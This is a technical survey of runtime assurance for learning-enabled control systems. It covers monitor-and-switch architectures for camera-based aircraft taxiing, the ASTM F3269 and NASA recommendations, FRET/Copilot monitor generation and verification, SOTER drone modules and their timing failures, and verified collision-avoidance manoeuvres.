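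*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to updates. It starts with a safe region and uses the agent's experience to propose a larger one. The system keeps the current shield until the proposed region passes a test on further data collected for certification.

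## Aircraft taxiing: monitors and switching logic generated from requirements

The monitors for the tank, the robot and the learning agents all need accurate measurements of the plant's state, such as a water level or the distance to an obstacle. When an aircraft taxis by camera, however, a neural network has to estimate its distance from the centreline from the images, and a steering controller acts on that estimate. If the estimate is wrong, even a correct controller can steer the aircraft off the runway. The monitor therefore needs a way to determine the aircraft's position without relying on the network's estimate.

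*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a runtime assurance system that Collins Aerospace, Kestrel Institute, Stanford University and the University of Minnesota built around such a network. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the work through its Assured Autonomy programme, in which it sought assurance that continues while a learning system operates (DARPA, 2020).

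Aviation software normally has to meet the DO-178C standard, which requires developers to show that a program implements its requirements and nothing else. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that a neural network can't meet this standard because nothing in its code traces back to a requirement, and tests that exercise every line of the code don't rule out unexpected behavior. The team accepted that the network might behave unexpectedly and tried to keep that behavior from affecting the aircraft's safety.

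### Independent estimates of position

The quantity to watch is the cross-track error, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline. Three monitors estimate it without the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up GPS velocity readings over time. The system prefers this estimate.
- The computer vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or has the larger error, and it also resets the GPS monitor's position.
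- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration readings, starting from the best estimate the other two supplied. The system uses it only when both of them are unavailable.

This order reflects how quickly small errors build up. A constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s shifts the position estimate by 3 m in a minute, while a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² shifts it by 18 m, because acceleration must be integrated twice to give a position.

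A monitor selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence. This works only if each monitor's confidence accurately reflects its error, since the selector will choose a wrong estimate if it has the highest confidence. Another monitor checks whether the current camera image resembles the network's training data. The system uses this result to help decide when to resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

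Cofer warns that the monitors and the backup may be no easier to verify than the network, which would be a problem for the whole approach. That seems unlikely for the GPS monitor, which does little more than addition. The vision monitor is a harder case because it has to handle many of the same shadows and worn markings as the network.

### Slowing down before stopping

The steering function here is a contingency manager that issues one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. It doesn't turn the aircraft. It chooses the command using the selected estimate, braking profiles and a runway database, and considers both where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest.

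Suppose the aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline, is heading 10° away from it, and can brake at 1 m/s². At 8 m/s it needs 32 m to stop and drifts 5.6 m further from the centreline while braking. If the position estimate may be off by 1 m, the contingency manager must order a halt by the time the estimated distance from the centreline reaches 3.4 m. At 4 m/s the aircraft drifts only 1.4 m while braking, so the manager can order the halt as late as 7.6 m.

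A SLOW command therefore gives the aircraft more room and more time, during which the network may recover and the monitors' uncertainty may shrink. The team wanted both because a stopped aircraft blocks the runway, and one of its requirements was to minimise unnecessary stops.

### Synthesis by refinement

The team synthesised the monitor selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. The position monitors use traditional algorithms that engineers can verify separately.

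Kestrel uses stepwise refinement. *Isomorphic Data Type Transformations* (2020) describes how a developer starts with a requirements specification s₀ and derives a chain of specifications s₁, s₂ and so on, each closer to a program, until the last one is code or a generator can turn it into code. Each step includes a proof that the new specification refines the previous one, meaning that anything that satisfies the new one also satisfies the previous one. Refinement is transitive, so the final program satisfies s₀.

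For example, a specification s₀ for a simple selector could require that the chosen monitor is available and that no other available monitor has a smaller error. This defines a correct choice but not how to find one, and it allows either monitor in a tie.

1. s₁ goes through a list of monitors and keeps the best one found so far. In a tie it keeps the earlier one. The proof shows that its result always meets s₀.
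2. s₂ replaces the list with a record that has exactly three fields. Every three-item list corresponds to one record and every record to one list, so the change loses no information.
3. s₃ replaces whole numbers of unlimited size with 32-bit integers. The proof needs a bound on the error values, because a number that wrapped around could make the worst monitor look like the best.

The attempt would also show that no program can refine s₀, because no choice satisfies it when all three monitors are unavailable. The developer has to add a case for this, such as returning "none", and specify that the contingency manager then orders a halt.

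Kestrel's APT toolkit carries out such steps inside the theorem prover ACL2. The developer picks a transformation, and the tool generates the next specification and a proof that links it to the previous one. ACL2 checks the proof. A bug in a transformation can make a step fail, but *A Versatile, Sound Tool for Simplifying Definitions* (2017) points out that the soundness of one of these tools depends only on ACL2. If a conventional code generator produces the final program, that generator must also be trusted.

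The method requires people who can work with the ACL2 theorem prover. *Syntheto* (Coglio, McCarthy and colleagues, 2022) describes a later front end that hides the prover behind a typed programming language and a notebook interface.

### Contracts between the parts

A correct selector and a correct contingency manager can still fail when combined, for instance if one reports metres and the other expects feet. The team modelled the architecture in AADL, a language for describing the components of embedded systems and their connections, and used the AGREE tool to check contracts between the components.

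A contract has two parts, an assumption about a component's inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. For the taxiing aircraft, a simplified set could look like this:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | each available monitor's stated error bound is true | its estimate is within the stated bound |
| Contingency manager | the estimate is within its stated bound | it orders HALT while the aircraft can still stop on the runway |
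| Brakes | a HALT command arrives | the aircraft stops within the braking profile |

The check confirms that each component's assumptions follow from the guarantees of the others, and that all the guarantees together imply the system's requirement. Engineers can then replace a component without repeating the whole analysis, provided the new one meets the same contract. In this simplified set, though, no component's guarantee establishes the selector's assumption that the GPS receiver's stated error bound is true. That depends on the satellites and the receiver, so someone has to establish it by other means.

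Another tool, Resolute, assembles the results into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe. The argument cites the diversity of the monitors, the synthesis proofs and the contingency actions.

### Tests with badly trained networks

To simulate a defective network, the team trained one only on morning images and had it steer the aircraft at 16:00, when the shadows fall differently. They trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. Cofer reports that in both cases the monitors kept the aircraft safe by slowing or stopping it according to the predicted cross-track error.

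Such defects are realistic. In a separate study, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for conditions that make Boeing's taxiing network fail, and found some in which the aircraft strayed from the centreline or left the runway.

The tests show that the parts work together and that the switch happens in time in these scenarios. But they are demonstrations and don't include failure rates or counts of needless stops. Both defects also come from lighting, which doesn't affect GPS. A fault that caused errors in both the preferred monitor and the network at once would be a harder test.

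### ASTM F3269 and NASA's recommendations

The demonstration followed the 2017 edition of ASTM F3269, a standard for using functions that haven't gone through normal aviation assurance. ASTM revised it as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) and lists that edition as active. When ASTM developed the standard, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft that contain such functions.

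F3269 calls the untrusted component the complex function and surrounds it with four kinds of trusted component. An input manager discards or flags invalid data and checks that readings are consistent. A safety monitor selects which component should be in control, and a switch connects only that component to the aircraft. One or more recovery functions serve as steering functions. If several monitors can select different components, an arbitrator must choose one.

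The designer must define two limits. The outer limit, called the predefined bounds, corresponds to the edge of the safe set S in the basic safety theorem, and crossing it counts as a system failure. The monitor activates a recovery function when the system crosses the inner limit, called the trigger threshold. This threshold must leave enough room for recovery.

F3269 also contains a formula for the states in which the system may operate. If D_R1, D_R2 and so on are the sets of states that each recovery function can handle, and D_M1, D_M2 and so on are those in which each monitor can detect misbehaviour, the covered states are

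(D_R1 ∪ D_R2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …).

A taxiing aircraft with good GPS on an icy runway could be outside this set, because the monitor would detect the drift but the brakes might not stop the aircraft in time. The formula evaluates one state at a time, so a separate requirement is that the designer quantify the delay from sensor reading to completed recovery.

F3269 requires the trusted components to reach the level of assurance set by a safety assessment. The designer chooses the method, which doesn't have to be a formal proof.

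*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), by two researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, offers preliminary recommendations intended to inform the US aviation regulator. They are stricter than F3269 in one respect. F3269 presents runtime assurance as a possible alternative to assurance at design time, but Brat and Pai reject the idea that a monitor relieves developers of their obligations towards the function it monitors. They want both kinds of assurance, as defence in depth, because the safety of the combined system is what matters.

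<br>

The taxiing demonstration supports their position. With a network trained only on morning images, the aircraft may never leave the runway, but it may stop there every afternoon, and every stop depends on the monitors and brakes working.

Brat and Pai also recommend that the monitor keep working in conditions that disable the function it monitors, and that engineers verify the recovery function from every viable state in which the monitor might call it. A vision monitor that, like the network, is weak in low sun would be a poor choice as the only check under the first recommendation.

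### From an English requirement to C

NASA has its own tools for generating monitors from requirements written in restricted English. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) follows one requirement through these tools. Under this requirement for ICAROUS, NASA's software for autonomous drones, an aircraft in flight must stay at least 250 feet from an intruder horizontally or at least 50 feet vertically.

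The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts sentences with up to six parts in a fixed order: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. The requirement becomes

in flight_mode the aircraft shall always satisfy (horizontal_intruder_distance > 250 | vertical_intruder_distance > 50)

Here "in flight_mode" is the scope, "always" is the timing, and there is no condition. FRET turns the sentence into temporal logic. With h and v for the two distances, the formula amounts to

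H(flight_mode → (h > 250 ∨ v > 50)),

where H means "at every step so far". FRET can also produce formulas about the future, but a monitor needs one about the past.

A tool called Ogma translates the formula into Copilot, a monitoring language unrelated to the coding assistants of that name. Copilot programs work on streams, endless sequences with one value per time step. The Copilot compiler then generates C code that uses a fixed amount of memory. For this requirement, the code needs to remember only whether the rule has held so far:

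`ok = ok && (!flight_mode || h > 250 || v > 50);`

`if (!ok) alert_operator();`

The steering function in this project is a person. The alert goes to the operator, who has to bring the aircraft back to safety.

The requirement changed slightly in translation, because "at least 250 feet" allows a distance of exactly 250 feet and "> 250" doesn't. This makes the monitor marginally stricter and does no harm here, but no later step would detect the change, because they all start from the version with ">". A more serious mistake would be easy to make. Dutle and colleagues describe the underlying ICAROUS setting as 250 feet horizontally "and" 50 feet vertically. A monitor that used "and" would require both separations, so it would raise an alarm about an aircraft ten miles away at the same altitude.

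FRET relies on people to catch such mistakes by reviewing the requirements, and it displays each one with an explanation in words, a diagram and a simulation over time. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes a project on an aircraft engine controller in which an industrial partner supplied 14 requirements in English, then checked the FRET versions in meetings and cleared up ambiguities. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) lists Copilot monitors among FRET's automatic outputs, along with contracts that a model checker can verify.

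As of 2020, NASA had systematically tested the translation from restricted English to logic on runs up to a certain length, but was still working on a proof that it was correct for runs of any length.

### Proving that the C code matches

The last translation, from Copilot to C, has the strongest evidence. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez et al., 2026) describes CopilotVerifier, which runs after the compiler and tries to prove that the generated C program behaves like the Copilot program it came from. Proving the compiler itself correct, as the CakeML developers did, would cover every program but takes years, while Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier in just under a year.

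The proof establishes a bisimulation, a correspondence between the states of two systems that every step preserves. For the separation requirement it goes like this:

1. At the start, the remembered value is "true" in both programs.
2. Assume that at some arbitrary step the remembered values agree, and give both programs the same inputs. The values are symbols standing for any possible input, so one calculation covers all cases.
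3. Run each program for one step. Check that the new remembered values agree, and that the C program calls `alert_operator` exactly when the Copilot program says it should.

By induction, the programs agree forever. CopilotVerifier turns each check into a formula and passes it to an automatic solver.

Monitors that remember more past values need more checks. In Scott and colleagues' main example, a thermostat averages the last five temperatures. The C program stores them in a five-slot array and overwrites the oldest each time, so the position of the oldest value keeps moving. The verifier must prove 5 goals about the starting state and 44 about a step. Of those 44, ten concern equal values, four concern the heating commands, and 30 confirm that the program never reads or writes outside the array.

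The verifier found bugs in the Copilot compiler, including reads outside an array. Another bug made the C version of a function that returns a number's sign give 1 for zero, where Copilot's definition gives 0. The developers have fixed all the bugs. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown verified monitors on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team relied on randomised tests to check limits on time and memory, and for further evidence against crashes.

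The guarantee has two gaps. CopilotVerifier analyses an intermediate form of the program that the C compiler Clang produces with optimisation turned off. If users turn optimisation on for the real aircraft, they have to trust Clang to preserve the program's behaviour. They also have to make sure that functions such as `alert_operator` don't overwrite the monitor's memory.

By default, the proof also does not rule out rounding errors. The verifier treats each floating-point operation as a black box and checks only that both programs apply the same operations in the same order. If rounding turns a true distance of 249.9999 feet into 250.0001, neither program raises an alert, and the proof is still correct. VeriPhy's interval arithmetic for the ground robot prevents this kind of error.

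### Watching the right quantity

CopilotVerifier doesn't address whether the specification is the right one, and the separation requirement shows how much that leaves open.

The monitor checks the safe set itself, so it raises an alarm only after the aircraft have lost separation. Scott and colleagues also verified a monitor for staying "well clear" of other aircraft, which predicts whether they will come too close. It uses the relative position s and relative velocity v to compute the time to the closest horizontal approach, −(s·v)/|v|². If an intruder is 2,000 feet ahead and 100 feet to the side, closing at 100 feet per second, the closest approach is 20 seconds away, at a distance of 100 feet. With limits of 250 feet and 30 seconds, the horizontal test fails now, although the aircraft are still 2,000 feet apart. The monitor raises an alarm if the vertical test fails too. CopilotVerifier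 proved its main goal for this monitor in under a second, but it would have proved the first monitor just as easily, even though that monitor's alarm comes late.

Each variable in a requirement also has to be connected to the right signal. FRET lets users name variables freely, and an engineer later connects them to data from the aircraft. If `horizontal_intruder_distance` receives the distance to the first intruder the system detected when another is closer, every proof still holds, but the monitor checks the distance to the wrong aircraft.

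This problem is more serious when the signal comes from a neural network. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) applies another monitoring tool, R2U2, to a network that tracks the runway centreline, in an architecture modelled on F3269. R2U2 checks temporal formulas while the system runs, typically once or ten times a second, and can switch to a fallback such as dead reckoning or a full stop. One formula checks that the network's estimate of the cross-track error stays below 30. This detects absurd outputs, but the check still passes if the network reports an error of zero while the aircraft drifts towards the grass. Cofer's GPS monitor would detect the drift because it doesn't use the network's output. R2U2 can also read independent sensors, but the designer has to write formulas that use them.

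Some of the thresholds come from statistics. He and colleagues simulated many taxi runs from different starting positions and recorded which ones stayed within a given distance of the centreline. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet, and about half stayed within 40 feet. The researchers warn that a looser limit may let the aircraft leave the runway. The simulations can show how often a limit would trigger, but whether it is safe depends on the width of the runway and the distance the aircraft needs to stop, which the contingency manager in Cofer's system takes into account.

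A short formula can fail to express what its author meant. One R2U2 property is meant to raise an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than 10 seconds. The published formula requires that, at every moment, the heading error stays above 10° until it falls to 8° or less, which must happen within 9 seconds. Under the usual definition of "until", a heading error of 9° violates this immediately, because it is neither above 10° nor at most 8°. A formula closer to the description would require that whenever the error exceeds 10°, it falls to 8° or less within 10 seconds. FRET's visualiser shows whether a requirement holds at each moment of a sample run, and a run in which the heading error passes slowly through 9° would show the difference.

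## A surveillance drone: combining several monitored modules

A drone that patrols a city on its own has several untrusted components, whereas the taxiing aircraft had only one, a neural network that steered by camera. On the drone, a planner picks the route, a flight controller follows it, and other software has to land the drone before the battery runs out. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework that gives each untrusted component its own monitor and verified replacement.

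In the case study, the obstacles stood still, the drone had an accurate map, and there was no wind. Even so, the controllers supplied with the open-source PX4 autopilot, which optimise for time, made the drone overshoot its waypoints and hit obstacles in fast manoeuvres. A learned controller usually followed a figure of eight but sometimes strayed dangerously far from it. Both kinds of controller worked well for most of each flight, so replacing them outright would have sacrificed a lot of performance.

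### What a module contains

A SOTER program consists of nodes, which are processes that run at fixed intervals and exchange messages on named channels called topics. The Robot Operating System (ROS), the usual software base for robots, works in the same way. A runtime-assurance module has six parts:

- the AI controller, or any other unverified node
- the safe controller, a verified node that serves as the steering function
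- the decision module, which is the monitor
- the decision period Δ, the time between two runs of the decision module
- the safe region S, which the plant must never leave
- the hand-back region H, a smaller region inside S.

Each module starts with the safe controller in charge. At every check, the decision module switches from the safe controller to the AI controller if the state is in H, and from the AI controller to the safe controller if any sequence of commands could take the plant out of S within 2Δ. Otherwise, the current controller stays in charge.

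The second rule does not depend on the AI controller's proposed command. It takes control away from the AI controller whenever the drone is too close to a wall, even if the drone is flying away from the wall. The water tank's monitor would have checked the command and allowed it. The advantage of the second rule is that the designer needs to know only the range of commands the AI controller can issue.

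### Why the module stays safe

Desai and colleagues call a module well-formed if it meets these conditions:

1. **Timing.** Both controllers run at least once every Δ, and they publish to the same topics.
2. **Safety.** From any state in S, the safe controller keeps the plant in S forever.
3. **Recovery.** From any state in S, the safe controller eventually brings the plant into H and keeps it there for at least Δ.
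4. **Hand-back.** From any state in H, the plant stays in S for at least 2Δ, whatever commands it receives.

The proof shows that an invariant always holds. While the safe controller is in charge, the plant is in S, and while the AI controller is in charge, no commands could take the plant out of S within the next Δ. At each check there are four possibilities.

- The safe controller stays in charge. The safety condition keeps the plant in S.
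- The AI controller takes over. The state is in H, so the plant cannot leave S within 2Δ. At most Δ of that passes before the next check, so at least Δ always remains.
- The AI controller stays in charge. The decision module has just confirmed that the plant cannot leave S within 2Δ, and the same argument applies.
- The safe controller takes over. The invariant held until this moment, so the plant will stay in S for another Δ under any commands. The timing condition ensures that the safe controller runs within that time, and from then on the safety condition applies.

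The recovery condition, which this argument does not use, ensures that the AI controller eventually gets control back. The stay in H has to last at least Δ because the decision module could miss a shorter one.

The look-ahead covers two periods because there are two waits, one until the next check and another until the safe controller runs. Suppose a drone can fly at up to 10 m/s and, for simplicity, can stop at once. With a Δ of 150 milliseconds, it covers up to 1.5 m between checks. A decision module that looked only one period ahead would leave the AI controller in charge 2 m from a wall, and by the next check the drone could be 0.5 m away. The decision module would then switch, but if the safe controller runs every 60 milliseconds, the old command could carry the drone another 0.6 m and into the wall.

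With the two-period rule, the decision module switches whenever the wall is less than 3 m away. In the worst case, the drone is at 3 m at one check, 1.5 m at the next and 0.9 m when the safe controller first runs.

The safety condition requires S to be a recoverable set. Desai and colleagues describe S for motion control as the space outside the obstacles, but for the proof to apply, S also has to exclude states from which a crash is unavoidable, as the recoverable set did for the car and the wall.

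### Handing control back

Earlier Simplex systems mostly specified when to take control away from the AI controller, not when to return it. If the thresholds for taking and returning control are close together, control can pass back and forth rapidly.

In the example, H must be at least 3 m from every wall to satisfy the hand-back condition. If H begins at exactly 3 m, an AI controller that turns straight back towards the wall can lose control again after one period. If H begins at 6 m, it keeps control for at least three periods. For motion control, Desai and colleagues used the largest H that the condition allows, so the two thresholds coincide and the proof guarantees the AI controller only one period of control at a time. A smaller H reduces switching but leaves the drone under its slow controller for longer. Desai and colleagues let the programmer choose both H and Δ.

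Other systems use different hand-back rules. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a minimum time under the safe controller so that the plant can settle. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) balance a pendulum and compute an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region of known recoverability under the safe controller. The safe controller takes over at 1 and gives control back below 0.1. They chose the gap between these thresholds by experiment, and it is much wider than SOTER's minimum.

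SOTER's recovery condition also sets no deadline. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a way to design backup controllers that are guaranteed to recover in time. The method saves processing power by switching between backups that run at different rates.

### From a declaration to running code

A programmer declares the motion-control module in one line:

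`rtamodule SafeMotionPrimitive = {MotionPrimitive, MotionPrimitiveSC, 150, PhiSafer_MPr, TTF2D_MPr}`

The line names the two controllers, the decision period and two functions. `PhiSafer_MPr` tests whether the state is in H, and `TTF2D_MPr` tests whether the plant could leave S within 2Δ. The SOTER compiler checks that the module is well-formed, generates the decision module and the code that connects it to the controllers, and translates the program into C. Both controllers run continuously, and a shared table determines which controller's output reaches the topics.

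The periods and topics appear in the program, so the compiler can compare them directly. The other conditions concern physics, and Desai and colleagues assume the designer can check them with existing tools. They used FaSTrack to generate a safe controller for the drone. They then worked backwards from the obstacles, using the Level Set Toolbox, to find every state from which the drone could hit one within 2Δ. A mistake in this analysis, or in the two functions that encode its results, would undermine the proof.

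The framework also includes a testing engine that tries the different orders in which nodes can run. It replaces third-party components with simplified models written in SOTER.

### Three modules on one drone

Desai and colleagues split obstacle avoidance into two guarantees. The planning module must produce a route free of obstacles, and the motion-control module must keep the drone close enough to that route to avoid collisions. To test the planning module, they put bugs into a route-finding algorithm from a third-party library so that some of its routes ran through obstacles.

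The battery module sits between the other two. Its unverified node passes the current route on to motion control, and its safe controller replaces the route with a landing plan. The decision module switches when

b − c < L,

where b is the current charge, c is the most charge that any commands could use within 2Δ, and L is the charge needed to land from the greatest height the drone reaches. If L is 15% and c is 2%, it switches below 17%. A drone with exactly 17% at one check has at least 16% at the next and 15% when the landing planner runs, which is just enough. Control returns to the unverified node above 85%, so someone has to recharge the drone first.

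Desai and colleagues define S here as any charge above zero. That definition is wrong as written, because a drone high above the city with 1% charge left will fall whatever the landing planner does. The switching test avoids the problem by keeping L in reserve. The region that satisfies the safety condition is the set of states with enough charge to land.

A composition theorem extends the modules' individual guarantees to the whole drone. If every module is well-formed and no two modules share nodes or publish to the same topic, all their invariants hold together. The proof is short because each module's invariant already holds however its surroundings behave, and adding another module can only restrict that behaviour.

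This makes modules easy to combine, but few modules can be proved safe in arbitrary surroundings. The battery module can't be, because its landing planner only produces a plan, which motion control must fly. If motion control could do anything, it could hover until the battery was empty. Even a correct motion-control module might interrupt the landing to push the drone away from a wall, and use more charge than L allows. The battery proof therefore needs an assumption about motion control, such as "any landing plan takes at most 15% of the charge, including interruptions".

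### What one module may assume about another

In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), Phan, Yang and colleagues had already worked out how to handle such assumptions. They used contracts like those for the taxiing aircraft, in which one component guarantees what another assumes.

In their example, a ground rover must never run out of power. Its mission planner sends it back to the last power station when the battery is low. The navigation component guarantees that the way back uses no more energy than the way out did. Suppose the rover has used 30 units of energy since leaving the station and uses at most 1 unit per period. Driving on for one more period could use 1 unit and add another to the return trip, so the planner must send the rover back when fewer than 32 units remain. The designer can calculate this threshold from the contract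 without analysing how the navigation component steers the rover.

However, only navigation's safe controller provides that guarantee, because the advanced controller might take a detour. So when the mission planner switches to its safe controller, navigation has to switch too, even if its own monitor has detected nothing wrong. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching. Desai and colleagues left it to future work because it complicates the architecture.

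The alternative is to analyse the system as a whole. If each of n modules can run under either of two controllers, this requires finding the recoverable region for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of controllers, or 1,024 for ten modules.

Modules can also compete for the same motors, a case that SOTER's composition theorem excludes. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem with two delivery robots. Each robot had monitors for collisions, for leaving the permitted area and for low battery. Each monitor had its own safe controller, but only one controller could drive the robot at a time. The programmers gave collisions the highest priority and the battery the lowest, so a robot with a low battery must still wait for the other robot to move, even as its battery drains. The battery guarantee therefore no longer follows, even if each safe controller is correct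 on its own. The paper describes combining the monitors' decisions as "still a manual step".

Recent research on shields has made contracts more flexible. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example of how designers lose safe options when every module must allow for the worst from the others. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each shield must ensure safety whatever the other agent does, both agents can only choose 0. If the second agent's shield guarantees that it will always choose 0, the first agent can safely choose 1.

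Such guarantees become risky when they are circular. If the planner is safe as long as navigation meets its guarantee, and navigation meets its guarantee as long as the planner is safe, both may fail together while both statements remain true. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) avoids this by ordering the agents so that each relies only on guarantees that don't depend on its own. Adalat and colleagues allow circular guarantees but certify them all at once, by calculating whether the permitted actions preserve every guarantee together. Their method works on finite models of cooperating agents, so using it for a drone's battery and motors would first require a sound finite model of both.

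### 104 hours of simulated flight

On a short course between four points, the drone took 10 seconds under the unverified controller alone, which could crash it, and 24 seconds under the safe controller alone. With SOTER switching between the two controllers, it took 14 seconds.

Desai and colleagues then ran the full system in a detailed simulator for 104 hours, flying about 1,505 km to random surveillance points. The unverified controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. In 109 cases a safe controller took over and, by their account, prevented a possible failure.

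The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every case the decision module had switched correctly, but the operating system did not run the safe controller in time. The share of emergencies that ended in a crash was 31% if the 109 takeovers include the crashes, and 24% if they don't.

These crashes happened when the program violated the theorem's timing condition, so they do not contradict the theorem. The compiler had checked that the safe controller's declared period was short enough, but the program relied on ordinary operating-system timers, which don't guarantee that a process runs when it is due. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes, but they had not yet tried one. They also flew the software on a real drone, a 3DR Iris, but reported no flight hours or takeover counts for it.

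### Making the timing condition true

The most direct remedy is to give the safe controller its own processor. Nesti and colleagues divide one computer with a hypervisor, software that runs several operating systems in isolation. The neural network runs on Linux. For the pendulum, the monitor and the safe controller run on a small real-time system with a reserved processor core. The monitor has the highest priority on that system and runs every 2 milliseconds. It also checks whether the network has sent a fresh command, and it switches to the safe controller if the command is late or the state is dangerous.

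In 10,000 measurements, the longest round trip to the network took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control period. A delay there reduces performance but doesn't affect safety, because the safe controller doesn't depend on the network. The pendulum monitor checks only the current state, without looking ahead, because computing time was limited and the recoverable region was a cautious estimate. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require looking ahead.

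Robots that use ROS need a scheduler whose behaviour engineers can analyse. Real-time support was one of the aims of its successor, ROS 2, released in 2017. But *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) reports that ROS 2's scheduling matched no algorithm that real-time researchers had studied, so they had to develop new analyses. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) shows how to run ROS 2 programs under classical schedulers, such as one that always runs the task with the earliest deadline. If engineers also had a limit on each node's running time, they could use established theory to prove SOTER's timing condition.

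Delays can also become part of the switching rule. Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, converts a safety margin into a time budget. If a margin h can shrink no faster than α(h), the time until it reaches its minimum is at least

∫ ds/α(s), taken from the minimum to h.

A drone that is 3 m from a wall and approaches it at 10 m/s at most has a time budget of 0.3 seconds. The system starts computing a new control law while the budget still covers the worst-case time to compute, send, verify and install it, plus two checking periods. If the budget at a check is one checking period or less, the fallback takes over.

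Malik's safety theorem assumes that this last switch is instantaneous, the assumption that failed in SOTER's 34 crashes. A designer could correct for this by adding the fallback's worst-case delay to the threshold.

Even with perfect scheduling, the machine itself has delays. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path while they injected steering faults. In 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations as the proof, looking one 50-millisecond period ahead kept the robot within 0.98 m of its path. On the real robot, looking one period ahead failed in every configuration, and the robot once ended up 11.44 m off its path. Looking ten periods ahead still failed in one configuration, but looking fifteen ahead kept the robot within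 0.69 m in every test.

The model had left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. Jäger and colleagues found the longer look-ahead by trial and error, so the evidence of safety for the real robot is experimental. They suggest adding the missing effects to the model so that they could calculate the look-ahead. Their decision module took 0.03 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds in the worst of 81,749 cycles, and they have not yet done the formal timing analysis that would explain the difference.

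## Collision avoidance: proving the steering manoeuvres themselves

A stationary ground robot is usually safe, so its steering function can just brake. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its steering function has to choose a manoeuvre when another aircraft is about to hit it, and a descent that avoids one intruder may lead into another. To prove such a steering function correct, a designer has to establish when each manoeuvre avoids a collision.

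*Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks* (Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) verifies steering manoeuvres using a dictionary of plans. A plan is a short sequence of actions, such as "descend, then descend faster", whose last action can continue indefinitely. Each plan comes with a formula that the controller can evaluate on the current state. If the formula is true, the plan is safe for unlimited time. The team, mostly from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, built both the monitor and the steering function from these formulas.

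### When a single manoeuvre is safe

The requirement is to avoid a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet of another aircraft horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Write Ψ(s, σ) for the formula that judges plan σ in state s. Kouskoulas and colleagues require a proof of two properties:

1. If Ψ(s, σ) is true, no motion that the plan allows ever violates the requirement.
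2. If Ψ(s, σ) is true, then after any time t, Ψ is also true of the new state and whatever remains of the plan.

Plans specify ranges because no pilot flies an exact trajectory. For example, the instruction "Descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, accelerating at a quarter of g or more" covers every pilot who complies. The formula must also cover everything the intruder may do.

*Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2017) gives the formula for aircraft. An analyst uses the horizontal motion to work out when the aircraft could be within 500 feet of each other. The formula uses the vertical motion to compute the highest and lowest altitude each aircraft could reach at each moment. The encounter is safe if, throughout each of those periods, one aircraft's lowest possible altitude is more than 100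 feet above the other's highest possible altitude. The altitude limits are parabolas while an aircraft accelerates and straight lines afterwards, so the check is whether a quadratic stays positive over an interval.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and one pilot is advised to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot keeps flying level for 5 seconds, then accelerates downwards at a quarter of g, about 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft reaches the required speed 3.1 seconds later, having lost 39 feet, and takes another 2.4 seconds to lose the 61 feet that bring it 100 feet below the other aircraft. The advice therefore passes if the aircraft stay more than 500 feet apart horizontally for at least 10.6 seconds after the pilot receives it.

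Uncertainty about the intruder makes the condition stricter. If the intruder may accelerate up or down at 1 foot per second squared, the plan needs 15.1 seconds. The intruder must also be out of horizontal range again by 34.9 seconds, because after that it could descend to within 100 feet.

### Switching between manoeuvres

The controller runs once every T seconds and sorts the current state into one of three regions:

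- **Safeable:** at least one plan will still be safe if the controller waits for T seconds before starting it, whatever the AI controller does in the meantime.
- **Critical:** no plan can wait, but at least one is safe if it starts, or continues, now.
- **Unsafe:** no plan in the dictionary guarantees safety.

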